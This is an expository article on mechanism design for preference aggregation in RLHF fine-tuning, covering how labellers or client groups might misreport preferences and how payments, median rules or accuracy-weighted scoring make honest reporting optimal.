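Companies that train language models also have to combine the wishes of people who disagree. A language model draws its answer from many possible answers, each with some probability. Developers commonly adjust these probabilities by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and use the judgments to fit a reward model, a function that gives every answer a score. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the people disagree, fitting one reward model to all their judgments is already a way of aggregating preferences, as *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) points out.

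People who know how developers combine their replies may have a reason to misreport. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) traces this to ordinary RLHF's resemblance to the Borda count, a voting method in which each ballot gives an option one point for every rival ranked below it. A labeller who wants one answer to come first can gain by marking its closest rival below answers they like even less.

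### Groups that submit their own scores

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider a platform that trains one model for several groups, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals in a city. Each group reports its size and its own reward model. Scores can't be negative, and in the version described here each group's favourite answer scores 1. A member's value for a trained model is the average score of its answers. The platform picks the model that maximises

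w_1 v_1(p) + … + w_n v_n(p) − D(p).

Here p is the list of probabilities the model gives to the answers, v_i(p) is the average score under group i's reward model, and w_i is the group's size. D(p) is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the starting model. Without this penalty, the model would give only the answer with the highest total score.

Suppose a hospital has three emergency doctors and three researchers, and the model can give a short, medium or long answer. The starting model gives each a third of the time. With the most common penalty, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the best model multiplies each starting probability by *e* raised to the answer's total score, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. (This takes the strength of the penalty as 1.)

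| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doctor's score | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Each researcher's score | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Total for all six | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Trained model | 30% | 40% | 30% |

If the doctors claim that long answers are worth nothing to them, the long answer's total falls to 3. The trained model then gives short answers 36% of the time, medium 49% and long 15%. The doctors' combined value rises from 2.01 to 2.25, while the researchers' falls from 2.01 to 1.80.

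Sun and colleagues prove that almost every group can gain in this way if there are no payments. If a group likes some answers more than others and gives even its least favourite a score above zero, it gains by lying, whatever the other groups report. If its lowest score is zero, it can still gain unless a particular balance condition holds for every answer, which they argue is very unlikely. Both theorems assume that the trained model gives every answer a nonzero probability, and the second also assumes a smooth penalty.

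### Charging groups for their influence

The penalty works like the offset in an affine maximizer, because the starting model is public and the groups' reports don't change the penalty for any model. The platform can therefore use the same kind of charges. To calculate the doctors' charge, it finds the best model for the researchers alone, which scores 2.33 after the penalty. For the model it actually trains, the researchers' part of the score is 2.00, so the doctors pay 0.33.

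| | Honest doctors | Doctors who score long answers at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the trained model | 2.01 | 2.25 |
| Charge | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Utility | 1.68 | 1.62 |

Roberts' formula requires the planner to fix the weights in advance, but the platform can still take the group sizes from the groups' own reports because size is part of a group's value. The three doctors' value for a model is three times one doctor's value, and the platform gives every group's value a weight of 1. This method assumes that a point of score is worth the same amount of money to everyone. If a point were worth twice as much to the doctors, they would do best to claim that there were six of them.

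The options are all the possible models, and there are infinitely many because the probabilities can be any numbers that add up to 1. A highest score still exists, unlike for a park of unlimited size, because no probability can exceed 1. But Roberts' theorem doesn't force the platform to use this formula, because the domain is restricted. For example, a group's value for a model that mixes short and long answers always lies between its values for a model that gives only short answers and one that gives only long answers.

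Other strategy-proof rules exist. For example, the platform could train the model to give the doctors' favourite answer half the time and the researchers' favourite the other half. Neither group would gain by lying, even without payments. No weights and offsets reproduce this rule, because it picks the medium answer when both groups narrowly prefer it, but never when the groups have different favourites and each likes the medium answer almost as much as its own.

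If the platform knows the group sizes, the possible reward models form a single connected set, so Nisan's limit on how far payments can differ applies. If the sizes are private, the connection breaks because sizes are whole numbers. Sun and colleagues restore it with a reward model that scores all answers equally. The size of a group with this reward model doesn't affect training, so the model connects all the sizes. With the KL penalty, a platform that never pays groups must therefore charge at least the amounts above. If it also promises that honest groups never lose by taking part, in some cases it can charge hardly any more, so it can't be sure of recovering the cost of training.

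The payments also add to that cost, since each group's charge requires one more training run, without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

- The platform can choose the comparison model from the versions it saved while training the main one. This needs no extra training, but a group's report affects which versions exist, so honesty is no longer certain to be best.
- The platform can train without the group but stop early. This keeps honesty best, but the platform may end up paying some groups.

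In practice, the platform will also measure scores with some error. If no score is off by more than ε, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by lying about its reward model.

Sun and colleagues tested the payments on Llama 2 7B, an open language model from 2023. In one task, a group that cared about harmlessness shared a model with a group that cared about humour. In the other, one group cared about the faithfulness of summaries and the other about their overall quality. The platform chose from a finite list of models, made by blending models that had each been trained on one reward model. A group could lie by inflating its size or by reporting scores tilted against the other group's preferences. Both lies made the resulting model more valuable to the group but raised its payment by more, so honesty gave the highest utility in every case.

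The tests show that, on a real model, groups would gain by lying if there were no charges. The proof for fixed lists already shows that honesty is the best strategy with charges, but it wouldn't cover a list built from the groups' reported reward models.

### One dishonest labeller

In ordinary RLHF, individual labellers give feedback by comparing answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what is possible without charging them. It assumes that each answer has known features and that a labeller's reward is a weighted sum of these. The more strongly a labeller prefers one answer to another, the more consistently they pick it, so the algorithm can estimate their weights from their choices.

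Suppose Ana cares only about brevity and Ben only about warmth, each with a weight of 1.

| | Brevity | Warmth | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

A method that maximises total value trains the model to give answer A, which is worth 0.5 to Ana. If she labels as if she disliked warmth, with a weight of −1, her weight cancels Ben's. Answer B, which is worth 0.75 to her, then has the higher reported total, 0.75 to 0.5. The same lie can work against MaxMin-RLHF, which trains the model to suit the least satisfied labeller. If Ben has a weight of 0.5 on each feature, answer A is worth 0.5 to both of them, and answer B is worth 0.75 to Ana and 0.375 to Ben. The method picks A if Ana is honest. If she lies, A appears worth nothing to her, so the method picks B.

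One labeller who lies can ruin the result for a large group. Suppose ten labellers have a weight of 1 on a feature that answer A has in full and answer B lacks. An eleventh cares about a second feature, of which B has 0.01 and A has none. B also has nearly the maximum amount of a third feature that nobody cares about. If the algorithm accepts weights of up to 10, the eleventh labeller can claim a weight of 10 on the third feature, and B narrowly wins. The total value falls from about 10 to 0.01. This lie works because the algorithm accepts weights far larger than the honest labellers have. Requiring every labeller's weights to have the same overall size would prevent it, but labellers who care more could not show it.

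Without payments, every strategy-proof method gets far less than the highest possible total value in some cases. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any such method could serve as a strategy-proof voting rule. By Gibbard's theorem on voting lotteries, it must then be a random mixture of dictatorships and schemes that can pick only two fixed options. Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite worth 1, and all share a second choice worth almost 1 to each of them, or almost 10 in total. A dictator picks a favourite worth about 1 in total, and a scheme with two fixed options rarely includes the shared second choice if there are many possible answers. In the worst case, a strategy-proof method for k labellers therefore gets at most 1/k of the highest total, however many comparisons each labeller makes.

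### Splitting the choice into votes

To escape this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that training can set the average amount of each feature independently, within bounds. Their algorithm takes the median of the labellers' weights for each feature, then aims for as much of the feature as possible if the median is positive and as little as possible if it is negative. This is in effect a separate majority vote on each feature, so labellers would gain nothing by lying if they could report their weights directly.

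But the algorithm can only estimate the weights from the labellers' comparisons. It finds a range of plausible weights for each labeller and picks the model with the best worst-case result over the plausible medians. Estimation errors can change the sign of a median, so a labeller may gain a little by lying. The possible gain halves when each labeller makes four times as many comparisons, provided the comparisons cover the possible models well. Labellers who overstate a weight without changing its sign don't weaken the guarantee on total value.

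Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude that the model approaches the highest total value as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. Their proof treats the median of many labellers' weights as close to the average, which isn't always true. If 40% of labellers give a feature a weight of 1 and 60% give it −0.1, the average is 0.34 and the median is −0.1. The algorithm would then minimise a feature it should maximise, and more labellers wouldn't help. The March 2025 version of the paper contains no experiments that show how often this matters.

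*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applies voting to questions instead of features. It assumes that each question offers two answers, that the developer knows which questions the model will face, and that people's utilities are linear in known features. Under these assumptions, a rule is strategy-proof if it settles each question by a vote in which extra support never hurts an answer. One such rule answers every question as a randomly drawn person would. The developer doesn't need a separate model for each person, because a single model can give each person the same average welfare as the random draw, exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

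They show that ordinary RLHF has the same average effect as picking a random labeller for each question and copying that labeller's reply, if the model gets the same questions in use as in training. It is therefore strategy-proof in the limit where labellers always choose the answer they prefer. This is consistent with the earlier examples where labellers gained by lying, because those labellers are less consistent in their choices. Someone with a faint preference might honestly choose the answer they prefer only 55% of the time, and could gain influence by always choosing it.

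Votes still don't measure how strongly people feel. Suppose 99 people prefer short answers by 0.01 and one prefers long answers by 10. Always giving long answers would raise total value by 4.5 compared with tossing a coin, while following a randomly chosen person's preference would lower it by 4.4. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss has no limit.

They found much smaller losses in data on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. In these data, minorities with strong preferences rarely faced majorities with weak ones. The data can't show how people would behave under the rule, because the participants had no reason to lie. In the language-model data, which came from 2,387 annotators, some people ended up worse off than under a model that chose at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues can prevent this by giving extra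 weight to anyone who would fall below a chosen floor. But those weights depend on people's reports, which Roberts' formula doesn't allow, and the researchers don't present the method as strategy-proof.

### Rewarding accuracy

Some feedback concerns facts. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, assume that the developer eventually learns which of two answers was better, for example from customers' experience. In each round, labellers report how likely they think it is that the first answer is better. The developer averages the reports using a weight for each labeller, and later updates each weight by

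new weight = old weight × (1 − α × squared error),

where α is a small number.

A labeller who thinks the first answer has a 60% chance of being better expects a squared error of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 from reporting 0.6, and 0.4 from reporting 1. Honest reporting keeps the expected weight as high as possible. Other ways of rewarding accuracy can encourage labellers to misreport. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, give the example of a weight of 1 for an absolute error of up to 0.2, 0.5 for an error of up to 0.5, and 0 for anything larger. The same labeller would then expect a weight of 0.3 from reporting 0.6 and 0.6 from reporting 0.8.

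Under their own rule, the combined reports become almost as accurate as the best labeller's. With five labellers and 500 rounds, the average squared error is at most 0.12 higher than the best labeller's. In simulations of this size, the most accurate labeller ended up with over 90% of the weight. When the developer could ask only one labeller per round, that labeller's share reached nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds.

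These results assume that labellers want weight for its own sake, or payment that rises with it. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that labellers care about how the final model behaves. A labeller who wants the model to favour a product could accept a lower weight in order to distort the result. In the last round, such a labeller has no future weight to lose and would have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

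Whether the median encourages truthful reports depends on the labellers' motive. With a choice on a single scale, such as a rating, the median gives labellers no reason to lie if they want the result to be close to their own view. Hao and Duan (2024) find that it isn't truthful when labellers want their reports to carry weight, because everyone tries to guess which report will be the median.

There is little evidence about which motive real labellers have. Hao and Duan mention weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain and online workers who answer screening questions falsely to get better-paid tasks, but neither group was trying to steer a model. The later paper limits the method to questions whose answers someone can check, such as whether a road was congested, which road sensors reveal after a delay. If these checks are wrong with probability ε, the most profitable lie differs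 from the truth by at most ε. For matters of taste, there may be nothing to check. Researchers have studied peer prediction, another way to encourage honest reports, for cases where the truth is unknown.

### Who could be charged

Kleine Buening and colleagues call payments "often impractical in real-world applications". Hao and Duan wrote in 2024 that payments involve complicated billing, and in 2026 that settling accounts with mobile users after every question is costly. Sun and colleagues instead consider groups of customers who have already agreed to share the cost of a model, so the charges only change how they divide that cost.

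Labellers are usually paid, so a developer could subtract each labeller's charge from a fixed wage without affecting the incentive to be honest. But calculating the exact charges would take an extra training run for every labeller, or 2,387 runs for the language-model data above. Under Hao and Duan's 2026 method, the developer could more simply pay labellers in proportion to their weights. Hao and Duan therefore object mainly to billing for each question, not to using money at all.

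Advertisers are the easiest participants to charge because they expect to pay. Ermis Soumalias, Michael Curry and Sven Seuken designed truthful payments for advertisers who want to influence a language model's answers. In the token auction that *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes, a language model represents each advertiser, and honest bidding is best if the method for combining the models responds monotonically to each bid. Sun and colleagues note that this auction doesn't deal with advertisers who misreport their preferences.

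*Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) applies VCG payments when the platform can find only a nearly optimal advertisement. If that advertisement's total value is within ε of the maximum, an honest advertiser can lose at most ε by taking part, and with n advertisers the platform may have to contribute as much as nε of its own money.
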